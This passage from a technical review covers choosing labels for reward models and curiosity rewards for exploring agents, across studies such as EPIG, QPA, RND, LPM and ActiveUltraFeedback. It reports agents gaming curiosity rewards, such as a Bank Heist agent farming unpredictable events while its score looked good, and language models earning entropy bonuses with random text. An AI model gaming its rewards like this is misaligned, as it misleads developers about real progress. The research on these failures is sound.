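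$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

Under random selection, every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, an example twice as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of about one half. The correction requires every example in the pool to have some chance of being picked, so a selector that always takes the top-scoring example has to add some randomness.

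The weights improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse in most of the image-classification tests. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new ones. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, which raises the training error. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the network worse. They still recommend the weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting is no longer an issue.

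The correction would also limit the influence of confusing cases. If they make up 1% of a pool and half of the selected examples, the weights bring their share of the training objective back to about 1%. But the confusing cases still use up half the labelling budget. The method also needs a fixed pool, so it can't be applied directly to a selector that writes its own cases.

It isn't always best to select data that resembles the data the model will be used on, either. Tang and colleagues show that a misspecified model's error also depends on whether the error from limited data adds to the model's built-in error or offsets it. Their selector favours questions that are informative, representative and likely to make the two errors offset each other. It had the lowest error in all three simulations. In two of them, locating a signal source and timing blood samples, its choices resembled the test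 data less than those of any other method.

### Information about predictions

Even with a perfect model of the evaluator, a selector that uses BALD can favour data of little relevance to the learner's predictions. The formula for expected predictive information gain (EPIG), the alternative from Bickford Smith and colleagues, is

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[H(y_* \mid x_*) - \mathbb{E}_{y}[H(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\big].$$

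Here $x$ is the candidate question, $y$ is its answer, $x_*$ is a random input of the kind the model will receive in use, and $y_*$ is its label.

The two measures can differ without limit. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a model of a curve that is needed only for predictions between 0 and 1, where the value at one point gives almost no information about the value at a distant point. When $M$ is large, measurements at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$ are all far from that interval and from one another. As $M$ grows, the information they give about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information they give about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

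In an experiment with two-dimensional data, each method chose up to 50 points to label from a pool of 100,000 in each of 100 runs. BALD did much worse than random choice because it kept picking points at the far edges, while EPIG handled the pool well. BALD's accuracy also fell as the pool grew, because larger pools drawn from the same distribution contain more extreme points. In another test, a network had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's lead over BALD was larger here than on a pool restricted to relevant digits, and it remained strong when the selector had no information about which digits mattered.

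Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth later proved that EPIG cannot exceed BALD, because an answer can inform the model's predictions only by informing the model's parameters. They also repeated the comparison using networks that had already learned from unlabelled images. Unlike BALD, EPIG reliably beat random choice, including on a task with photographs from ImageNet.

EPIG relies on the same assumed model of the answers, though, so it also gives Query C a high score if the user's preference matters for later predictions.

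### Comparisons that the policy does not need

A similar problem arises in reward learning, where an agent needs accurate rewards mainly for the things it does now or might soon do. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a square to a goal, using a reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of short stretches of movement. One selector picked the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and another picked pairs at random from everything the agent had done. Both often chose movements that the agent's current policy would hardly ever make. A third selector, which used only recent movements, led to faster learning.

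Hu and colleagues then tested a full method, QPA, on six simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. QPA picks pairs at random from the ten most recent trajectories, using a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty. With the same number of comparisons, it clearly outperformed two established methods that select pairs by ensemble disagreement on all six walking and running tasks, and it also did well on the robot-arm tasks. QPA makes two other changes to training, so the gain isn't due to the selector alone, but adding only the selector to one of the older methods also helped. When QPA drew 20% or 50% of its pairs from the agent's whole history, it performed worse.

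A program answered every question in these experiments by comparing the true rewards. It never guessed, so confusion can't explain why the disagreement-based selectors did worse. Their questions had clear answers, but those answers were of little use to the agent at that stage. The remedy produces a reward model that is accurate only near the agent's current behaviour, so it needs fresh comparisons as that behaviour changes. In some of the harder tasks, QPA stopped improving once the comparisons ended.

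In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also favour movements that the current policy is likely to make, but rank the resulting pairs by ensemble disagreement. They note that when a program labels the pairs, choosing those with a predicted preference near 50% works about as well as ensemble disagreement, but they expect it to work less well with people because it tends to pick pairs that are hard to judge. That is plausible, and it means that results with scripted answers are weak evidence of how often a selector will confuse a human labeller.

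### When people really disagree

Labellers may also give different answers because they want different things. Suppose 60% of labellers want short replies, 40% want thorough ones, and each labeller would answer the same way every time. They would disagree with each other even though none of them answers at random or lacks knowledge.

A reward model with a single scale can't represent a 60/40 split between users who want short replies and users who don't. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, it fits the 60% figure by giving short replies a reward about 0.4 higher, and it would do the same if every user chose the short reply six times out of ten. A language model trained to maximise this reward will give everyone short replies, including the 40% who don't want them, and more labels won't change that.

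The selector also handles the split badly. Once several such reward models have all learned the 60% figure, their predictions match, so the estimated information gain is zero and the selector drops the question as noise. Yet a particular user's answer would provide 0.97 bits to a learner trying to find out what that user prefers. If the learner instead assumes that everyone shares one preference and reports it with 95% reliability, it makes the same error as with Query C. After six votes for short replies and four against, it assigns more than 99.7% probability to people wanting short replies.

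Besides learning several reward functions, as Bıyık proposed, developers can train a model to predict how evaluators split. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this for judgements of sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They argue that training on majority labels makes models overconfident about borderline texts. Their model gives a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. In the first phase of training, texts on which annotators agreed count more towards learning the label, and texts on which they disagreed count more towards learning the reasons for disagreement. The second phase rewards the model more the closer its confidence is to the actual split. Lu and colleagues report that this reduced overconfidence on borderline texts without reducing accuracy, and that the model did better on unfamiliar data.

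The splits in this study are rough estimates of how opinion divides, because each text had only three to six annotators. If a population is evenly divided on a text, five random annotators will split four to one or five to zero 37.5% of the time. Five people who guess can also produce the same split as five people with firm but opposing views, so a model trained this way could learn to present an evaluator's incompetence as a difference of opinion.

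### Letting the evaluator say "I can't tell"

Guesses would do less harm if evaluators could decline to choose. Hu et al. and Feng et al. both require them to choose a side. If the user in Query C could say "I can't tell", and was equally likely to do so under either hypothesis, that answer would leave the learner's belief at 50%. The question would be wasted, but it would not create false confidence.

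The selector could also learn from such replies which questions to avoid. If it assigns a 90% probability to "I can't tell" and still treats the other replies as 95% reliable, the computed gain of Query C falls from 0.71 bits to 0.07. But the extra option could make a selector that uses only predictive entropy worse. Three equally likely replies have an entropy of 1.58 bits, against 1 bit for two, so some confusing questions would score higher.

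"I can't tell" also has to be separate from "About Equal", the third answer that Bıyık and colleagues tested, because a user who can't judge two options, unlike one who finds them equally good, has revealed nothing about the reward. "I can't tell" also works only for evaluators who know they are guessing. A labeller who is confidently wrong about which program is safer will still pick one, and the learner will still count the answer as 95% reliable.

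## Curiosity rewards and unpredictable noise

A human labeller can at least say "I can't tell", but a curious agent has only its own model's prediction errors to go by. A random event therefore produces as much reward as a discovery, and can keep producing it for longer.

### Surprise as a reward

Developers add curiosity rewards when the ordinary reward is too rare to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room and 0 for everything else. With that reward alone, the agent never found the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The bonus at each step was the agent's surprise at what it saw next:

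$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image the agent sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ turns an image into a list of features. The model $p$ learns to predict the next features as the agent moves around. Once the model has learned a room, the bonus there is small, and the agent does better by going somewhere new.

If the next image is random, the bonus never shrinks to zero. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the agent would earn an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome, so it will seek out the most random events it can find. A model that is poor or lacks relevant information can cause the same problem even in a world with no randomness.

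Researchers have known of this flaw for almost as long as the method has existed. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) describes an earlier design that rewarded an agent for its model's errors. As the model learned, its errors were supposed to fall, and the agent would get "bored" and move on. Schmidhuber warns that such an agent will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, and proposes rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. With this new reward, in a partly random test world with 100 states, the model's error on the predictable parts fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The test did not include the older reward for errors, so it can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding noise.

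Burda and colleagues tested the stock example of the television by putting one in their maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning for both versions of curiosity they tried, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Burda and colleagues built this maze because they had not seen the problem in their video games. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, later found it in an unmodified Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks reappear in random places whenever the car enters or leaves. A curious agent learned to drive in and out repeatedly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car,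 but the area it covered fell sharply. A developer who watched only the score would have concluded that the agent was exploring well.

### Changing what the agent predicts

One remedy is to leave the noise out of the prediction task. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of each leaf, but the leaves don't affect the agent either. They train a network to look at two consecutive images and work out which action the agent took in between. The features $\phi$ that the network learns for this task (inverse-dynamics features) have no reason to describe the leaves. A second network predicts the next features, and its error, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, is the reward:

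$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2.$$

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze with the goal about 270 steps away. When they replaced 40% of the image with white noise, the agent still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

The method fails when the agent controls the noise. If one action changes the channel, a change of picture is good evidence of that action, so training favors features that include the screen. In the maze used by Burda and colleagues, the television slowed down two versions of the agent, one of which used inverse-dynamics features.

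Random network distillation (RND) replaces the question about the future with one that always has a definite answer. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a target network $f$ with fixed random weights converts each image $x$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce them. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r = \|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2.$$

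The paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, a random target, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict the target, and training that fails to find the best predictor. An exploring agent should look for error caused by too little data. RND removes the second and third causes, because the same image always produces the same numbers and the predictor can be as large as the target network. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

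But RND only measures whether an image is new. A television with a few channels soon becomes familiar, while one that never repeats a picture can supply new ones forever. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with unrelated photographs. This action trapped both agents that used RND and those that used inverse-dynamics features. The researchers suggest that RND remains vulnerable when a trap contains many new images.

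### Ensemble disagreement

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, keep the question about the future but ask five models. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|f_i(x_t,a_t) - \bar f(x_t,a_t)\right\|^2,$$

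where $\bar f$ is the average prediction of the $k$ models. For a random event, the variance falls to zero once the models have learned the average outcome. The prediction error of a single model stays high, because an average of many random pictures doesn't look like any one of them.

One test of this used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by another 0, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell to almost zero in both cases, while prediction error stayed higher after a 1. In a maze with a television and remote control, the disagreement reward worked better than prediction error, but without the television the two did about equally well.

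Pathak and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on objects it had not seen in training. The agent trained on disagreement touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error. The two trained agents used different learning algorithms, so disagreement may explain only part of the gap between them.

Disagreement has two weaknesses. It fades slowly, because the models must train on a lot of the noise before they agree on its average. It can also fade too early, as it did when the networks of Jiménez and colleagues all failed to fit the same learnable curve.

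### Subtracting the estimated noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead train one network to predict both the next observation and the size of its own error. The reward is the actual squared error minus the predicted one, averaged over the $D$ numbers that make up an observation:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_{t+1,j}-\hat s_{t+1,j})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\right].$$

The network learns the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ by minimising, for each number it predicts,

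$$\frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2.$$

A larger variance reduces the first term's penalty for error but raises the second term. With $\lambda = 1$, the best $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared error. With that variance and $\eta = 1$, static earns an average reward of zero.

The subtraction can also remove the reward in places that are learnable, if the network has learned how large its errors are there but not yet how to reduce them. The digit experiment of Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth suggests that this will happen in practice, because much of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty disappeared with more data. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean subtraction, and that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where an exploring agent is supposed to go.

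In their experiments the method still worked well. One set of experiments used small grid worlds of four or six rooms, where an action that did nothing else filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for prediction error, but hardly affected the agent that subtracted the noise. In Mario and Space Invaders, the new method did best when the television was present, but RND and inverse-dynamics features did better when it was absent. For these games Mavor-Parker and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2, so a correctly estimated source of noise lowered the agent's reward, which drove the agent away. In Bank Heist, subtracting the noise led the agent to visit more of the maze but earn a lower score.

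### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the model. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) illustrates this with red boxes containing easily learnable patterns and blue boxes containing white noise. An agent rewarded for progress needs only to learn to open the next red box.

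*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives the reward as

$$r_t = \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\theta_t) - \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are the model's parameters before and after it learns from the observation $s_t$. According to the paper, pure noise earns nothing under this formula. That is correct for a model that already knows the odds, but a model that is still estimating them does get a reward.

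For example, suppose an agent can visit two places. In one it tosses a fair coin, and in the other it presses a switch that always lights a lamp. The agent doesn't know that the coin is fair or that the switch always works. For each place it has a large ensemble of models, each with a different fixed probability of heads, or of light, spaced evenly between 0 and 1. After each visit, the agent gives more weight to the models that predicted the outcome well. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the ensemble's weighted average prediction for heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, and the same formula applies to the lamp.

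The table shows four possible rewards. The figures for the coin are averages over all possible sequences of tosses.

| Reward | Place | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (bits) | Coin | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| | Lamp | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Disagreement (variance) | Coin | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| | Lamp | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
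| Progress on the outcome just seen (bits) | Coin | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| | Lamp | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Progress on new outcomes (bits) | Coin | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Lamp | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

By the tenth visit, the prediction-error reward is nearly eight times as large for the coin as for the lamp, and the coin's average never falls below 1 bit. The disagreement reward is also larger for the coin at that point, but it is approaching zero for both. The early reward for the coin is reasonable, since the agent doesn't know at first that the coin is fair.

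Rewarding learning progress steers the agent away from the coin if the agent measures progress on new outcomes. The formula above instead tests both versions of the model on the outcome that the new version has just learned from. One head makes the model expect more heads, so it seems to have improved even though the next toss is still random. Measured on new outcomes, ten visits to the lamp bring a total of 0.87 bits of progress. Ten visits to the coin bring −0.06 bits, because the agent's initial guess of 50% was exactly right and the first few tosses pull it away from that value.

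Measuring learning progress also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper specifies that the agent must test the old and new models on the same data, in principle its entire history. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible method for measuring it was known, which is partly why they turned to inverse-dynamics features.

### Learning progress monitoring

Hou and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate, which they call learning progress monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and retrains at regular intervals. The error model predicts how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made on average in the same situation. It learns from a short queue of recent errors, with 100 or 128 entries in the experiments, so the agent doesn't have to keep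 the old model. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on the next observation and $g$ is the error model's prediction. Because of the logarithm, halving the error earns about 0.69 whether the error was large or small. In front of a television, the current model does no better than the old one, so once the error model has learned the usual size of the error, the average reward is about zero.

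Hou and colleagues prove that a reward of this form is at least $\text{IG}/c$, where IG is the information gained about the dynamics model's parameters and $c$ is a positive constant. They also prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, under an extra condition, that the information gain is zero when the reward is zero. The lower bound doesn't establish their claim that the reward is a monotone indicator of information gain, because the less informative of two observations could still earn the larger reward. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise, and they acknowledge that the analysis is hard without this assumption. The proof also scores the trained model on its training data, whereas the algorithm scores it on the next observation, which the coin example suggests is the better test.

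A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. It states that comparing the retrained model with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even though the agent has learned something. The counterexample requires an earlier model that fits the data better than the retrained one. This is impossible if the retrained model is the best fit available, and Hou and colleagues say they choose the best-fitting model in practice.

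The experiments are more persuasive. On the handwritten digits, LPM's reward for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. EDT, which rewards observations for being unlike earlier ones in the same episode, kept giving higher rewards to the random transitions.

Hou and colleagues next tested each method ten times per condition in a 3D maze with 2,176 states. In one condition, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. LPM visited the most states in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, EDT was slightly ahead of LPM, at 1,276 against about 1,269. Averaged over the three conditions, LPM visited 7.6% more states than the next best method.

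Hou and colleagues also compared seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, with five runs each. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions that each agent visited.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
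| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME (also rewards novelty within an episode) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Adding noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the other methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's six-point lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because the reported spread of its own results was 14.6 points. The clearest result is the collapse of inverse-dynamics features, which would be expected when the agent controls the noise.

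On three Atari games, each with and without noise, LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. Its score with noise was 3.9% lower in Space Invaders, 4.7% lower in Up'n Down and 0.3% higher in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM earned meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while RND needed more than 40 million. LPM's reward faded as the agent exhausted the familiar rooms, then jumped when the agent entered a new area.

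These tests don't settle whether a fall in error is the right measure of learning. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that it isn't always, because a model can be changing in useful ways while its error stays level or rises for a time. An agent rewarded for reducing error would then move on too early from what it is learning. The paper counts LPM among the methods with this weakness and proposes measuring changes in the model's parameters instead.

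### Novelty and entropy bonuses for language models

Researchers have also added exploration bonuses to language model training, where the ordinary reward is often just 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest bonus increases with the entropy of the model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and is meant to keep the model from settling too soon on one way of answering.

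The size of this bonus matters. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained normally with an entropy weight of 0.001, but at 0.005 its entropy exploded by training step 40. The paper attributes this to the number of choices a language model has, since it picks from hundreds of thousands of tokens at each of several thousand steps and so has many ways to earn the bonus with random text. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) adds that existing techniques for keeping entropy from falling too low can also make it explode.

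An entropy bonus is not a curiosity reward in the stricter sense of *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), because it needs no model of the environment. That paper requires a model that learns during the interaction, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen with that reward in mind.

A language model that learns from its context improves its predictions as it reads, without any change to its weights. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* argues that the model's successive errors can't, in general, provide a low-compute measure of learning progress, because measuring progress requires a second test on observations the model has already seen.

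Results with RND are mixed. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) applied RND to a language model's final layer to reward novel actions, and on coding tasks it did worse than both ordinary training and an entropy bonus. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), which separates exploration from the main training objective, found RND especially effective among novelty bonuses for mathematics. In its preliminary experiments, several intermediate layers gave a cleaner signal than the last layer alone. This may explain part of the difference, though the tasks and training methods also differed. In either case, a language model can produce new text endlessly, just as a television showing noise can produce new pictures.

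One safeguard is to reward novelty only when the answer is correct. *XRPO* (2025) gives extra weight to correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability, and warns against rewarding "spurious randomness". *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also restricts its bonus to correct answers and caps it at 20% of the maximum ordinary reward. Random text rarely leads to a correct answer, so requiring correctness blocks the easiest way to get the bonus, though a model could still add odd wording to a correct solution.

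The restriction also withholds the bonus on problems the model can't yet solve, where exploration would help most. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method called i-MENTOR that instead applies its prediction-error reward only to incorrect attempts. According to the survey, simply adding such rewards to the task reward can distort training, and most methods give them a fixed weight, which may not suit other tasks or later stages of training. Restricting a bonus by correctness also requires an answer key, which a challenger that writes its own questions doesn't have.

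## Choosing comparisons to train a reward model

Curiosity rewards require only computation, but every comparison used to train a reward model takes a labeller's time. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons of two summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. A method that selected better comparisons could save much of this time. To be useful, it must produce a better reward model than the same number of random comparisons would, and methods that select for uncertainty often don't.

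### A mixed record

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots and Atari games, choosing comparisons on which an ensemble of models disagreed. According to Gleave and Irving, this saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks, and the benefit varied widely between tasks.

One possible reason for such variation is the unlearnable questions that Karamcheti and colleagues found in visual question answering, which they call collective outliers. These form clusters of similar questions, unlike ordinary outliers, which stand alone and are often just labelling errors. To find collective outliers, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer throughout training. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence started low and stayed low. They inspected 100 of these at random from two datasets, and every one belonged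 to a recognisable cluster.

Uncertainty sampling picked these questions because the model's confidence was low, and BALD picked them because the model's predictions varied. A third type of selector, which looks for examples unlike those already labelled, picked them because the model never learned to represent them well, so they kept seeming new. Random choice picked them only in proportion to their number. After Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth.

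Outliers may not explain all of that improvement. If they made up at most 30% of the pool, then at least 40% of the questions in the removed half were not outliers. The removal rule multiplied average confidence by its variability, so it also discarded questions that the model found easy from the start. The method also needs correct answers for the whole pool, so a developer could use it to diagnose a labeled pool but not to filter questions before paying for labels.

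Gleave and Irving ran the test on language reward models, using people's judgements of summaries. At each step, a selector picked one of 16 random comparisons, up to a total of 4,096 picks. One selector picked the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. Another picked the one on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. A third picked a random member of the ensemble, then the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward. Over five runs, none of the three significantly outperformed random choice.

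They suspect that the first selector failed because human choices are much more random on some comparisons than on others, often random enough to obscure what the model has yet to learn. The ensemble was supposed to separate the two, but its members all started from one pretrained language model, and their disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. Choosing one comparison out of 16 is also mild selection, which limits both the potential benefit and harm.

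Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, got a better result from the same collection of human judgements. They blame earlier failures on poor uncertainty estimates and on batches full of near-duplicates. Their selector, BAL-PM, gives each comparison the score

$$\hat U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta \hat H(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\hat U$ is the information gain estimated from an ensemble. $\hat H$ is the entropy that the set of chosen prompts would have with $x$ added. It favours prompts far from their neighbours, in areas from which the selector has taken few so far. To reach the same accuracy in predicting people's choices, measured by log-likelihood, BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles.

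So selecting comparisons by uncertainty can beat random choice with real human labels, at least when the method also selects for variety. Near-duplicates seem a weaker explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, since they made each pick from a fresh random group of 16. Melo and colleagues also built their ensemble differently, training small networks on top of a frozen model with 7 billion parameters, while Gleave and Irving retrained every ensemble member, each a much smaller model.

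### The most uncertain pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback

Those studies tested only the reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also tested language models trained on the chosen pairs. Thirty open models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response to each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted the reward of each response, and the spread of their predictions served as the uncertainty. A selector then picked two of the 30 responses to each prompt. The judge, the language model Qwen3-235B, rated both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. The ensemble was retrained after every 64 prompts.

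Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on each finished dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better response higher. They also used each dataset to train a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They tested the language model on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality.

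The selector called INFOMAX picks the most uncertain pair. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted difference in reward between two responses, $w$ the sum of their uncertainties times a constant, and $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ the Bradley-Terry curve. INFOMAX maximises the width of the plausible range for the judge's preference:

$$s(\Delta + w) - s(\Delta - w).$$

This rule favours pairs with similar predicted quality, because the curve is steepest at zero. With $w = 2$, the width is 0.76 for a predicted tie and 0.26 for a predicted difference of 3. Melikidze and colleagues describe the rule as ignoring predicted quality, which is true only of the absolute level. Adding the two uncertainties can also mislead, because a pair still gets a high score if the 20 networks disagree about how good both responses are but all rank them in the same order.

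The table compares INFOMAX with random choice and six other selectors. The score gap is the difference between the judge's average ratings of the preferred and rejected responses. The last two columns give the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the language-model tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Selector | What it picks | Score gap | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
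| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| INFOMAX | The most uncertain pair | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that may be the best | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MAXMINLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DELTAUCB | The largest plausible difference | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
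| MAXMIN | The best and worst after the judge rates all 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DELTAQWEN | Always the same small and large Qwen models | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

INFOMAX improved the language model about a third as much as random choice did, and about an eighth as much as DRTS did. Its reward model scored 0.019 higher than random choice's, just under the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Across three other sets of prompts, INFOMAX's reward model did better than random choice's on two, by 0.021 and 0.031, and worse on the third, by 0.054. Its language model did worse on all three. Replacing DPO with either of two alternatives widened the language model's deficit. With one of them, IPO, the model trained on INFOMAX's pairs lost almost all its ability to solve the mathematics problems, while the model trained on random pairs improved.

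INFOMAX mostly picked responses from small, old models. The ensemble was confident about the large, recent models, which almost always scored well. Small models sometimes wrote a good response but often failed, so their rewards were harder to predict. The ensemble's uncertainty probably did reflect a lack of knowledge, and the judge could rate the responses. But a pair that informs the reward model can still be poor training data for a language model. DPO on INFOMAX's pairs trains a model to favour mediocre responses over slightly worse ones. The preferred responses averaged only 3.67 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for random pairs, and the rejected responses were only half a point below the preferred ones.

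Some labels on close pairs may also have been arbitrary. When the judge gave whole-number scores in a preliminary test, 14.7% of pairs tied. Melikidze and colleagues switched to averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which removed every tie. After that change, even a tiny difference in the judge's probabilities decided which response was preferred.

DTS and MAXMINLCB failed for a similar reason. Both are good at finding excellent responses, so they paired one excellent response with another. DELTAQWEN's fixed pairs produced the best language model but by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

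The case for large gaps is stronger for language models than for reward models. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 DRTS pairs gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. In a separate check with five random seeds, DRTS averaged a gain of 0.114 on the language-model tests and DELTAUCB 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random choice. For the reward model, their averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random choice. The higher figures in the table come from single runs with settings that Melikidze and colleagues had tuned for each selector.

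### Random choice during online training

Selection may matter less when all the responses come from one model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied online DPO, where the model being trained keeps writing new responses for the judge to compare. Their selector works in two stages. It first takes the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from $M$ sampled responses as

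$$H(y \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y^{(m)} \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model. From those prompts it takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which measures how much more probable training has made each response.

Neither stage selects for pairs on which the judge's answer is uncertain. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, even if a judge could easily rank any two of them. The second stage favors pairs the model already ranks most firmly. The experiment therefore can't show whether near-ties are useful.

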